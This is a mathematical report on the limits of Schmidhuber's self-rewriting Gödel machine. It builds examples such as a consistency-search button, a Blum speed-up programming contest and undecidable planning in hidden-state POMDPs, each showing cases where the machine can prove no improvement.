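The designer can also shorten the search by adding useful theorems to A as extra axioms, so that the machine does not have to prove them. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems these should be. Others have dropped the proof requirement. The system in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), for example, accepts a rewrite on statistical evidence that it helps.

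## Environments and utility functions for which no target theorem can be proven

Schmidhuber mentions "pathological examples" but gives none, so the two main examples below, a button and a programming contest, were made for this report by applying standard theorems to his machine.

Read literally, his remark needs only a trivial example to be true. If the utility function gives 5 whatever happens, no program is better than any other, so a sound system never proves that one is. This is not a flaw in the machine. In a more interesting example, a better program would exist, but the machine could never prove that it is better.

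### Four reasons why no proof turns up

The utilities may be undefined. If switching leads to something like the Pasadena game, which has no expected value, the target theorem compares a number with nothing, and it is neither true nor false. (Some proof-checking software gives such sums a default value of 0. A machine that followed this convention might prove target theorems about them, but the theorems would be meaningless.)

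No improvement exists if the utility function is constant or the machine already runs the best possible program. In both cases, the strict target theorem is false, but the relaxed one is true for any program that does equally well.

An improvement may exist even if A can neither prove nor disprove that it is one. In the choice between left, right and staying put, one more fact would have settled the question. The button example below is harder because the axioms already describe the environment completely.

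Finally, a proof may exist but be too long for the machine to find while it is still useful.

| Situation | Target theorem | Proof in A | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities undefined | Neither true nor false | None with any meaning | A different utility function |
| No improvement exists | False | None, if A is sound | None needed |
| Improvement independent of A | True | None | More axioms |
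| Proof too long | True | Exists | More time, or axioms that shorten the proof |

From inside the machine these situations can look the same, since the search simply goes on without finding anything.

### A button that pays as long as mathematics is consistent

Let A consist of ZFC, the standard set theory, and complete descriptions of the machine, its environment and its utility function. Utility is total reward, as in Schmidhuber's equation 1. The machine runs forever, and computation doesn't reduce its utility. (If it did, the machine could at least prove that it should compute less.) The machine can press a button at cycle 1,000,000 and at no other time. Its initial policy is not to press the button, and a machine that doesn't press it receives a reward of 0 in every cycle.

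If the machine presses the button, the environment starts going through the proofs of ZFC one by one, looking for a contradiction. At step $n$ of this search it pays $2^{-n}$ if it still hasn't found one. If it finds one, it charges 1 and stops. As long as ZFC is consistent, the payments add up to

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\cdots = 1.$$

If the first contradiction turns up at step $k$, the total is

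$$\big(1-2^{-(k-1)}\big)-1 = -2^{-(k-1)},$$

which is −1/512 for $k=10$. Pressing is therefore worth 1 if ZFC is consistent and slightly less than 0 if it isn't, apart from a loss of 1 in the extreme case where the very first proof is a contradiction. It is never worth exactly 0.

This calculation can also be done in A, so a proof in A that pressing is worth more than 0 could be extended in a few lines to a proof that ZFC is consistent. The descriptions of the machine and the environment only define particular programs, and definitions cannot introduce a contradiction, so A would also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that is impossible unless A is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, then pressing the button is better than ignoring it by 1, but A contains no proof that it is better.

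The environment's search is a standard device in logic. Fenner expresses a system's consistency as a statement about a program, FindContradiction, which halts if and only if the system is inconsistent. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) states in an appendix that a system settles whether such a search ever stops if and only if it settles its own consistency. If A is sound, it cannot prove that ZFC is inconsistent either, so the value of pressing is independent of A.

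The machine cannot prove whether the payments ever stop, although given enough time it could work out any particular payment by running the environment's program itself. The difficulty does not come from infinite utilities, chance or missing facts, because the total utility lies between −1 and 1, the environment is deterministic, and $M$ contains a single distribution.

The environment can also be small. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smallest known Turing machines for which ZF cannot prove whether they halt. (A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose program is a table of states. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and leaving that axiom out doesn't change which machines can be proven never to halt.) The first, in 2016, had 7,910 states. The record was 432 until 11 October 2026 and had fallen to 215 ten days later, after several people worked on it with help from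 ChatGPT and Claude. The 215-state machine searches for a proof of 0 = 1, so a button could run on it.

*Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (2019) uses a similar construction, taking an ordinary learning problem and making every hypothesis output only zeros unless a certain Turing machine halts. ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that the machine halts, so whether the algorithm learns is also independent of ZFC. The paper admits that this set-up "feels illegitimate", because a learner with such a condition attached is hardly an attempt at learning. The same objection applies to the button, since no one would build it except to make this point.

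### Carrying on, and the relaxed rule

A machine that carries on might later find another program and press the button. A proof technique can avoid this complication by choosing $t_1$ a few cycles before the offer, when it is too late for another switch. Carrying on is then provably worth 0, and the target theorem for a program that presses the button is that pressing is worth more than 0, which is unprovable.

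An earlier $t_1$ does not help. Everything the machine does before the offer is a finite computation, and A can prove how it turns out by following it step by step. A can therefore prove whether the switch program would press the button, and whether the machine would press it if it carried on:

- If both would press, or neither would, the two utilities are equal and the target theorem is false.
- If only the switch program would press, the target theorem is true exactly when ZFC is consistent, so A cannot prove it.
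- If only carrying on would lead to a press, the switch program's one effect is to prevent it. That is an improvement only if ZFC is inconsistent, which a sound A cannot prove.

No switch program has a provable target theorem, so the machine reaches cycle 1,000,000 with its original code and ignores the button.

A still does not press the button under the relaxed target theorem, which replaces "higher" with "at least as high". Pressing never has a utility of exactly 0, so it is at least as good as ignoring the button only if ZFC is consistent. The environment subtracts 1 for a contradiction because, if it only stopped giving rewards, A could check that the first proof on the list does not derive a contradiction and conclude that pressing has a utility of at least 1/2.

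The relaxed form allows rewrites that leave the total at 0. One of these deletes the searcher, which permanently rules out a press. No series of such rewrites can end in a press, because at some point the searcher would have to prove that a future with a press is at least as good as one without.

### Stronger axioms and a matching button

The button example works only because the environment searches a system at least as strong as the machine's own. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so if the environment searched Peano arithmetic instead, the machine could prove that pressing the button is worth 1.

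The designer can defeat the original button in the same way, by adding "ZFC is consistent" to A as an axiom. But the new system has its own button, which searches that system's proofs. Adding the new system's consistency as an axiom leads to a third button, and so on. Much stronger axioms have the same problem. For example, BusyBeaverWiki lists a 493-state machine for ZFC with an added axiom about certain enormous infinite sets, called subtle cardinals.

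### A machine that knows how long it will live

Suppose the machine knows that it will live for only 2.2 trillion cycles after the press, and that the environment takes one step of its search per cycle. The value of pressing then depends only on whether the search finds a contradiction in its first 2.2 trillion steps. If it doesn't, A can prove this by checking each step, and pressing is worth very slightly less than 1. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) notes that even a very weak system can prove such finite statements by checking each possible proof. Schmidhuber likewise dismisses the infinite domains behind results such as Rice's theorem as irrelevant to a machine that encounters a limited number of events in a limited life.

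The machine still has to finish the proof before cycle 1,000,000, and a proof that follows 2.2 trillion steps one at a time is far too long.

There is a shortcut for this button. If the environment tests every string of bits in order of length, it gets through all strings of up to 40 bits in 2.2 trillion steps. The machine therefore only has to prove that ZFC has no contradiction whose proof is at most 40 bits long. That is about five characters of text, so a contradiction that short is unlikely. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews how long proofs of such statements have to be. In 1979 Harvey Friedman showed that if a system proves that it has no contradiction of length $n$, the proof must be at least about $n^{\varepsilon}$ long, for some positive $\varepsilon$. He asked whether a fixed power of $n$ would also be enough, and Pudlák later showed that it is. According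 to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), a program can also write these proofs out quickly. A proof technique could use this method, and the length of its proof would then depend on a power of 40 instead of on 2.2 trillion.

The environment can block this shortcut by searching a stronger system, such as A with the axiom "A is consistent" added. The proofs that *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* describes for this case formalise the brute-force search, so their length is exponential in $n$. A machine that relied on them would need at least about as many steps as the environment, and the offer would have expired long before it finished. Pudlák has conjectured that no fixed power of $n$ bounds the length of the shortest proofs in this case. He warns that conjectures of this type must be extremely hard to prove. One of them,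 about proofs in a sufficiently weaker system, would imply that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

Adding axioms can also help here by shortening proofs. *Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975) recounts Gödel's 1936 observation that adding an undecidable statement to a system as an axiom also gives much shorter proofs of some theorems the system could already prove. If the designer added the axiom that the searched system is consistent, the machine could prove in a few lines that no contradiction turns up in 2.2 trillion steps.

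All this assumes that the axioms set an upper limit on the machine's lifetime. If they specify only that the lifetime is finite, the proof has to cover every possible lifetime, and the original problem returns.

### Discounted rewards

The button's rewards shrink quickly, as discounted rewards do, but its penalty does not. However late the penalty comes, it outweighs all the rewards so far. Two histories with the same first billion rewards can therefore have utilities of 1 and just below 0, which violates the continuity condition that guarantees that a best policy exists.

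Suppose instead that the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the utility function weights step $n$ by $2^{-n}$. The rewards add the same utility as before, but a penalty of 1 at step $k$ now subtracts only $2^{-k}$. If no contradiction turns up at the first step, the worst that can happen is a penalty at step 2, and pressing then still has a utility of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. A can therefore prove that pressing is better by checking only one step.

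More generally, suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a program can compute every reward that each of two courses of action would bring. After $N$ cycles, the remaining rewards of either course are worth at most $10\times 0.9^N$. If one course is better by 0.01, adding up the rewards from the first 73 cycles is enough to prove it. The better course is then ahead by more than 0.005, and the remaining rewards of the other course are worth less than 0.005, so they cannot reverse the order. A smaller advantage takes more cycles to prove, but any true advantage can be proven after finitely many. The argument also covers environments that involve chance, if a program can compute the probabilities and each cycle has finitely many possible inputs.

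A finite proof may still come too late. One of the two courses is for the machine to keep searching, and a proof that follows that search step by step takes longer to write out than the search takes to run, so it can't be ready by $t_1$. The machine needs a shortcut, such as the upper limit on rewards in the lever example.

Even with discounting, some ties cannot be proven. Suppose that pressing the button brings no payments, only a discounted charge of 1 if the environment ever finds a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, pressing the button and ignoring it are both worth 0. The relaxed target theorem for pressing is then true, but A cannot prove it, because no finite number of cycles rules out a later charge.

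### A consistent system that proves a harmful switch

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem assumes that A is consistent, but a version of the button with the rewards reversed shows why this isn't enough. The machine now loses $2^{-n}$ at step $n$ while the search finds nothing, and gains 1 if it finds a contradiction. Pressing the button is then worth −1 if ZFC is consistent and slightly more than 0 if the search finds a contradiction late.

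Adding the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" to A gives a new system, A\*. If ZFC is consistent, the new axiom is false, but A\* is still consistent. If A\* were inconsistent, A would prove that ZFC is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

It is easy to prove in A\* that pressing is better, because A\* implies that ZFC is inconsistent, and therefore that the search will find a contradiction and pressing is worth more than 0. With $t_1$ just before the offer, this gives a target theorem. The machine switches, presses the button and loses utility of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on forever. According to the Global Optimality Theorem, starting the switch program has higher utility than waiting, but it actually has a utility of −1, and waiting has 0.

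Soundness would rule out this mistake. So would a weaker property that Fenner calls computational soundness, which means that the system never proves that a program halts when the program runs forever.

The machine would not learn from experience either. A\* proves that the search finds nothing at step 1, nothing at step 2, and nothing at any other particular step the machine cares to check. It also proves that the search finds something eventually. No finite list of observations contradicts this, because the axiom does not give the step. Logicians make sense of such a system by interpreting its numbers to include "nonstandard" ones, which are larger than every ordinary number. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* describes how a Turing machine can halt, according to such a system, after a nonstandard number of steps. The payment of 1 would arrive at a step of this kind, which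 the machine never reaches. (The learnability example relies on a nonstandard number too, as its time limit, so nobody could run that learner. The button's environment is an ordinary program.)

### Functions with no fastest program

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem, to which Schmidhuber also refers, leads to a different kind of example. Blum proved in 1967 that for any computable standard of "much faster", there is a computable function $f$ such that for every program that computes $f$, another program computes it much faster on all but finitely many inputs. The standard could be, for instance, that the faster program takes at most the square root of the other's time. The theorem applies to the faster program too, so the sequence of ever faster programs never ends. Under the square-root standard, if one program takes a trillion steps on a suitably large input, the next takes at most a million,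 and the one after that at most a thousand.

van Emde Boas explains how to construct such a function. List all programs, and give program $j$ a time limit of $h(x-j)$ steps on input $x$, where $h$ grows extremely fast. Programs further down the list have tighter limits. To calculate $f(x)$, run the programs up to number $x$ on the input $x$, and note which ones finish within their limits. Ignore any that an earlier input has already caught in this way, and let $f(x)$ be one more than the largest output of the rest. Every program caught like this gives a wrong answer, so a program that really computes $f$ must always exceed its limit.

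Calculating $f$ this way is slow, mainly because the programs at the top of the list have such high limits. But each program is caught at most once, so beyond some input none of the first $u$ programs is caught. A faster program for $f$ can therefore store the answers up to that input in a table and skip those $u$ programs on larger inputs. The larger $u$ is, the faster the program runs on large inputs.

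It is hard to know how long the table has to be, because some of the first $u$ programs are never caught, and no general method can distinguish them from those that will be caught later. Knowing how many of the $u$ programs will eventually be caught would be enough. For $u=10$ the number is between 0 and 10, so there are eleven candidate programs, one for each possible number, and one of them is both correct and fast. If the assumed number is too low, the program stops checking too early and may give up to ten wrong answers. If it is too high, the program never stops making the slow checks. Blum proved in 1971 that no procedure can turn every program for such a function into a much faster one.

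Suppose an environment requires the machine to submit a program for $f$ by cycle 1,000,000, then runs that program on the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. The machine's utility is 1 if every answer is right and all but finitely many arrive within the square root of the time taken by a reference program, and 0 otherwise. The machine's initial policy is to submit the reference program, which gives a utility of 0.

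The reference program comes from Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. It searches through the proofs of A for programs that provably compute $f$, along with provable limits on their running times. It spends most of its time on the program with the lowest limit found so far. If A can prove that a program $p$ computes $f$ within $t_p(x)$ steps, the reference program needs at most

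$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p\cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

steps, where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the limit, and the constants $c_p$ and $d_p$ do not depend on $x$. The limit can be $p$'s own running time, which takes no longer to calculate than running $p$. The reference program is therefore slower than any provably correct program by at most a constant factor and an additive constant.

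If A is sound, the reference program computes $f$, so by Blum's theorem some other program wins the contest. But A cannot prove that any particular program wins. Suppose it proved that submitting $p$ is better than continuing. Utility is never negative, so $p$ would have to win, and A could prove that $p$ always gives the right answer. The reference program would then take at most a constant multiple of $p$'s time plus a constant. On all large inputs this is less than the square of $p$'s time, so $p$ would miss the time limit and lose. A would therefore have proved a false statement, contradicting its soundness.

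Hutter writes that the reference program avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring programs that have no proof of correctness. Only programs without such a proof can win in this contest.

By contrast, the relaxed target theorem can be proven here for every entry, because the reference program is certain to lose and no entry can do worse. The machine may therefore submit any entry, and wins only by luck.

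The speedup in Blum's theorem holds on all but finitely many inputs, which makes the theorem less relevant in practice. As van Emde Boas remarks, a program that becomes faster only on inputs beyond $10^{1000}$ is worthless for practical computing. Storing a longer table can make the program fast on more early inputs, but the program then becomes unpredictably large. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that there is no computable way to bound both the size of the faster program and the number of inputs on which it is slower. A machine with a known, finite lifetime receives only finitely many inputs, and Blum's theorem guarantees no improvement on those.

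### Whether people would do better

Schmidhuber is not worried by any of these limits, because where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is hard to fault as a claim about proof. A mathematician who accepts the consistency of ZFC can prove that the original button is worth pressing, but the designer could have given the machine the same assumption. And if a program could list everything the mathematician would ever accept as proven, there would also be a button that the mathematician could not prove worth pressing.

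People do not have an independent proof that mathematics is free of contradictions, either. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes a sceptic called Ulphia and discusses what could persuade her that searching Peano arithmetic for a contradiction is a waste of time. She might accept a proof, in some weaker system that she trusts, that any contradiction would be too long for anyone to feasibly write down. But Pudlák and others conjecture that the length of such a proof grows faster than any fixed power of the length of the contradictions it rules out. If so, any proof short enough to show Ulphia would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

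People can, however, act without a proof. Suppose someone runs the button's search for 1,000 steps before the offer and finds no contradiction. Pressing can then lose at most $2^{-1000}$, and it may gain 1. Anyone who thinks there is even one chance in $10^{300}$ that ZFC is consistent should press. The machine can prove the same limit on its loss but cannot use it. The probabilities in its utility function describe the environment, and this environment is deterministic. In standard probability theory, the statement that ZFC is consistent has a probability of either 1 or 0, and A cannot prove which. Schmidhuber's machine has no rule for betting on its own uncertainty about mathematics, as a person does. His reply therefore does not cover the button, because a person can decide to press it without being any better at proving things.

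Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, object that a Gödel machine can never go beyond what follows from its initial axioms, even when it rewrites them. They would drop the proof requirement and let a system move to a successor that preserves its existing reasoning and settles at least one question it could not settle before. They accept that such a step may fail or introduce new inconsistencies. For the button, though, two successors meet both conditions: one adds the axiom that ZFC is consistent, and the other adds the axiom that it is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, a machine that adopts the first earns 1 from the original button, while a machine that adopts the second declines that button and loses 1 on the reversed one. Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that several successors can meet their conditions and that nothing provable in the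 old system decides between them.

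## Undecidable planning under partial observability

The environment behind the consistency button searches through more and more proofs, so its memory has to grow without limit. An environment with a few dozen states and known probabilities can cause the same difficulty if the agent cannot see the current state, even when nothing in that environment refers to proofs or to the agent.

### A lamp in the dark

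A finite text can fully describe a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) if it has finitely many states, actions and observations, and all its probabilities and rewards are rational numbers. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, call a POMDP with only one possible observation a blind MDP. The agent in a blind MDP learns nothing from its observations, so a policy that doesn't randomize is just a sequence of actions, or plan. The expected reward of a randomized policy is an average over plans, so at least one plan does as well or better.

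For example, an agent without sensors controls a lamp that is initially off. The action *up* turns the lamp on with probability 1/2 if it is off, and leaves it on otherwise. The action *down* turns it off with probability 1/2 if it is on, and leaves it off otherwise. If the lamp is on with probability $p$, *up* changes that probability to $(1+p)/2$ and *down* changes it to $p/2$.

| Plan | Probability that the lamp is on after one step | After two steps |
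|---|---|---|
| down, down | 0 | 0 |
| up, down | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| down, up | 0 | 1/2 |
| up, up | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the agent gets a reward of 1 when the lamp is on after two steps, the last column gives the expected utility of each plan. The four plans lead to four different beliefs. If we write 1 for *up* and 0 for *down*, the plan read backwards gives the binary digits of the final probability. For example, "up, down" gives 0.01 in binary, which is 1/4. The lamp has only two states, but the probability that it is on encodes the agent's full sequence of actions. After 30 steps, more than a billion beliefs are possible.

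Michael Rabin introduced probabilistic finite automata in 1963. They have finitely many states, read a string of letters, and change state at random with probabilities that depend on the letter. According to *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata* (Fijalkow, 2017), Rabin's first example calculated the same binary number as the lamp.

### A puzzle with cards

The best plan for one lamp is easy to find, since choosing *up* every time is optimal. Comparing two lamps is much harder, because it can encode a puzzle called the Post Correspondence Problem. Each card in the puzzle has one string on its top half and another on its bottom half. The player has to lay cards in a row so that the top strings, joined together, read the same as the bottom strings. Each card may appear any number of times. For example, laying down the cards 1/10 and 01/1 in that order gives 101 on both halves.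 No algorithm can decide for every set of cards whether a solution exists, even if every set has only five cards.

Now let the agent control two hidden lamps, with one action for each card. Playing a card applies its top string to the first lamp and its bottom string to the second, with 1 as *up* and 0 as *down*. After the card 1/10, the lamps are on with probabilities 1/2 and 1/4. After the card 01/1, both probabilities are 5/8, because the strings match. (Zeros at the start of a string leave a lamp off, which could make different strings look the same. Writing 10 for every 0 and 11 for every 1 prevents this.)

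The reward has to depend on whether the two probabilities are equal, although the environment only contains lamps that are on or off. Fijalkow describes a way to do this. Toss a hidden coin at the start to pick one of the lamps. A trial succeeds if the coin picked the first lamp and it ends up on, or picked the second lamp and it ends up off. If the lamps are on with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the trial succeeds with probability

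$$q=\tfrac12 p_1+\tfrac12(1-p_2),$$

which is 1/2 exactly when $p_1=p_2$. The environment runs two independent trials with the same cards. When the agent chooses *stop*, it wins if one particular trial succeeded and the other failed. This has probability $q(1-q)$, which is 1/4 if $q=1/2$ and less otherwise.

The agent therefore has a plan that wins with probability at least 1/4 if and only if the cards have a solution. Stopping before playing any card counts as a loss. An algorithm that could answer this question about utility for every environment would also solve every card puzzle, which no algorithm can do. The environment needs only 19 states: 16 combinations of two coins and two chosen lamps, plus a start, a win and a loss.

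In *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, Rote proves undecidability for a seven-state automaton with fixed transition probabilities. Only the starting distribution varies between instances. The result holds whether the acceptance probability must be at least 1/7 or more than 1/7. For the strict version, Rote adds a small positive term that shrinks as the strings get longer. This term lifts a perfect match above the threshold but is too small to make up for any mismatch.

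### From automata to planning

The emptiness problem is to decide whether some string makes a probabilistic automaton accept with probability above a threshold. An automaton becomes a blind MDP when its letters become actions, its state is hidden, and a *stop* action is added that wins if the automaton is in an accepting state. Each string is then a plan, and its probability of acceptance is the plan's probability of winning.

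In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) used this connection to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP and threshold, whether some policy exceeds the threshold over an unlimited horizon. Their results answered a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis raised in 1987.

A 1989 proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton rules out even an approximate answer. The card puzzle isn't enough to show this, because a near miss can win with probability very close to 1/4. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) explains the proof in detail.

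The proof starts from a two-counter machine, a program that can only test two counters for zero and add or subtract 1. Such machines can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can decide whether they halt. The agent's plan has to spell out the complete record of a run that halts, with each counter's value written as a row of identical symbols. The environment can check most of the record, but it has too little memory to compare the lengths of two long rows. It compares them by tossing coins:

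- For "different", it tosses a red coin twice for each symbol in the first row and an orange coin twice for each symbol in the second.
- For "same", it tosses a blue coin and a green coin once each for every symbol in either row.

A side scores if at least one of its coins always lands heads and neither of the other side's does. If the rows are equally long, all four coins get the same number of tosses, so both sides are equally likely to score. If the rows have 10 and 22 symbols, the red coin needs only 20 heads, while the blue and green coins need 32 each. "Different" is then more than 2,000 times as likely to score as "same". (A separate counter catches any difference in length that is not a multiple of 12.)

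The environment counts a record as correct if "same" scores in every comparison, and as incorrect if "different" does. Both verdicts are extremely rare, so the agent has to repeat its record many times. Rote estimates that a run of $m$ steps takes about $5\cdot 4^{m^2}$ repetitions, or more than $10^{15}$ for five steps. The agent wins at the first "correct" verdict and loses after ten "incorrect" ones. Some plan wins with probability above 0.99 if the two-counter machine halts, and no plan wins with probability above 0.01 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could estimate the best probability of winning to within 0.4 would therefore solve the halting problem.

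### Which utilities, and which comparisons

Besides winning, the results of Madani and colleagues cover total reward with and without discounting, long-run average reward, and the probability of avoiding certain states. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) credit them with the strict versions for the three reward criteria, and prove that the non-strict versions for total and average reward are also undecidable. The table covers expected reward, and "best value" means the least upper bound over all policies.

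| Utility | Is the best value above $c$? | Is it at least $c$? | Can an algorithm approximate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward, unlimited horizon | Undecidable | Undecidable | No |
| Long-run average reward | Undecidable | Undecidable | No |
| Discounted reward | Undecidable | Open | Yes |
| Total reward over a fixed number of steps | Decidable | Decidable | Yes |

The environment can give a reward of 1 when the agent wins, if utility is total reward, or in every cycle after the win, if utility is average reward. In both cases, the expected utility equals the probability of winning, so the gap between 0.01 and 0.99 rules out approximating it.

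Discounting removes this gap, because a win at the end of a very long plan is worth almost nothing. The strict comparison is still undecidable, as we can see by letting *stop* pay 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With discount factor $\gamma$, a plan that stops after $n$ steps and wins with probability $a$ is worth

$$\gamma^n(2a-1).$$

This is positive exactly when $a$ is above 1/2, and never stopping is worth 0. Deciding whether some policy is worth more than 0 is therefore the emptiness problem again. But deciding whether some policy is worth *at least* 0 is trivial, since never stopping achieves this.

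The 1999 abstract extends the undecidability results to approximation in general. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) restricts this to undiscounted utilities. An algorithm can approximate a discounted value by ignoring rewards far in the future. Avoiding bad states forever is an exception among the undiscounted cases. *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to approximate the highest probability of doing so, using upper and lower bounds that converge.

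The answers in the table also hold when the probabilities are uncertain. Latha and colleagues assume that the probabilities at every step come from a given set, in whatever way is worst for the agent. This resembles judging programs by their worst case over $M$, except that the probabilities may change from one step to the next.

### From undecidable to unprovable

Undecidability leads to independent statements here, as it does with the halting problem. If a sound formal system A could prove, for every POMDP and threshold $c$, either that some policy wins with probability above $c$ or that no policy does, we could decide the problem by searching through A's proofs. So there is a finite environment, with all its probabilities written out, and a threshold for which A can prove neither statement.

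In this environment, no policy wins with probability above $c$. If one did, its probability of having won would exceed $c$ after some finite number of steps, and A could prove this by calculating the probabilities, as in the table for the lamp. A can therefore prove any such improvement that exists, but it cannot always prove that none exists.

This matters for the target theorem when carrying on means searching for a better plan. For example, Condon and Lipton's method can build an environment from a two-counter machine that halts if it finds a contradiction in A. Winning is worth 1, but the agent can instead claim a guaranteed 1/2 at any time before it starts its plan. The agent's initial code never claims the 1/2. It calculates each possible plan's probability of winning in turn and carries out the first plan whose probability is above 0.9. Computation and waiting don't reduce the agent's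 utility, and it can't rewrite itself after cycle 1,000,000.

If A is consistent, no plan is good enough, so the initial code searches forever and earns 0. Just before cycle 1,000,000, running a switch program that claims the 1/2 is therefore better than continuing the search. But a proof of this in A would show that the search never succeeds, and therefore that A is consistent, which a consistent A cannot prove. This environment has a fixed number of states, unlike the one behind the button, but the agent's search for a plan grows without limit.

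With discounting, A can fail to settle whether the best value exceeds a threshold only if the two are exactly equal, as with the button. An agent may therefore be unable to prove that its current policy is the best, but still able to prove that no other policy is better by more than a billionth. I think this makes the discounted result much less worrying in practice.

### Restrictions that make planning decidable

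If the agent could see the lamp, it would need only one fixed choice for each of the two states, so there would be four rules to compare. In general, the best policy for reaching a target in a finite, fully observable environment makes a fixed choice in each state. Bertrand and colleagues explain that linear programming can find this policy's probability of success in polynomial time, without trying every rule.

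Planning is also decidable over a fixed number of steps, because there are only finitely many histories, but the number of policies grows very quickly. With two actions and two observations after each action, there are 128 deterministic policies for three steps and about $10^{308}$ for ten. For expected total reward, Latha and colleagues list this problem as PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

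Another option is to limit the agent's memory. Asadi and colleagues describe a blind agent that can *wait* or *commit*. Committing in the starting state loses. Each wait may move the agent to a second state, where committing wins. If the chance of moving is 1/2, waiting $n$ times before committing wins with probability $1-1/2^n$, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. An agent without memory cannot count how many times it has waited, but it can commit with probability 0.01 in each cycle, which wins about 98 per cent of the time.

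For an agent with unlimited memory, an algorithm can decide whether some policy reaches the target with probability exactly 1, but no algorithm can decide whether policies can get arbitrarily close to 1. Asadi and colleagues prove that the second question is NP-complete if the amount of memory is fixed, so a program can check a proposed solution quickly but may take a long time to find one. With fixed memory, an algorithm can also decide whether some policy reaches the target with at least a given probability, by checking whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution.

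Every physical computer has limited storage, but even this restriction can leave too many programs to check one by one. Ten bits of memory allow 1,024 memory states. In each state, a deterministic program for the blind lamp chooses one of two actions and one of 1,024 next memory states, so there are $2048^{1024}$ possible programs, or more than $10^{3000}$.

*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the environment to those where the current state, the action and the new observation together determine the next state. It proves that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target in all such environments. The example of the robot in one of two identical rooms meets this condition while the robot listens for the charger, because the room stays the same. The lamp example does not, because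 the lamp may or may not turn on after *up*, and the agent cannot observe which happened.

*Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2024) shows that an algorithm can approximate the long-run average reward in ergodic blind environments, which are roughly those where the starting state matters less and less over time. In the lamp example, each action halves the starting state's influence. Finding the exact value is undecidable even in this class.

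## Improvements that every proof-checking agent misses

The button, the programming contest and the hidden lamps are single examples, and a designer could avoid each of them by changing the environment or adding an axiom. Other theorems apply to whole classes of programs and show that an agent relying on one fixed set of axioms misses infinitely many true improvements, although missing them doesn't always leave it worse off.

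### Questions about what a program computes

The oldest of these results is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The modern form, given in lecture slides from the University of Basel, applies to any set of computable functions other than the empty set and the set of all computable functions. For any such set, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program computes a function in the set.

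Suppose, for instance, that an algorithm could pick out the programs that square their input. Given any program $r$, we could write another program that runs $r$ and then squares its own input. The new program squares its input if $r$ halts and outputs nothing if $r$ runs forever, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem covers only questions about the function a program computes. An algorithm can decide whether a program has more than 100 lines, or whether it halts within 1,000 steps on a given input. Fox (2024) considers traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral, and concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait. A Gödel machine's utility may also fall outside the theorem, because it can depend on a program's speed as well as its output.

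In his 2009 paper, Schmidhuber cites Rice's theorem and Blum's when he warns of cases where the machine never proves a target theorem. In a list of answers to common questions, he replies that the machine ignores undecidable improvements. He also objects that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, not one machine with a limited life.

This objection is partly right. No algorithm can answer the squaring question for every program, but for any one program the answer is either yes or no, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" will get it right. But unprovability does affect single programs, since a sound A must leave the question open for some particular program, as with the halting problem. A limited life doesn't always help either, because the proofs may still be too long to find in time, as in the button example.

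### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

An improvement is a relation between two programs, the current one and its replacement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study whether an automatic check can recognise this relation. They give each program $p$ a very simple score:

$$J(p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p \text{ halts on input } 0 \text{ and outputs } 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

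A program $q$ is an improvement on $p$ if $J(q)>J(p)$, that is, if $q$ outputs 1 on input 0 and $p$ doesn't. A certifier is a program $V$ that reads $p$ and $q$, always halts, and either approves or rejects replacing $p$ with $q$. Ideally it would approve every improvement and nothing else. A certifier can trivially avoid rejecting an improvement by approving everything, or avoid approving a replacement that isn't an improvement by rejecting everything.

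Moser and colleagues prove that no certifier can achieve both halves. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p)=0$. Now write a candidate $q$ that runs the certifier on the pair $(p,q)$ and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

$$q(0)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } V \text{ approves } q,\\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ rejects } q.\end{cases}$$

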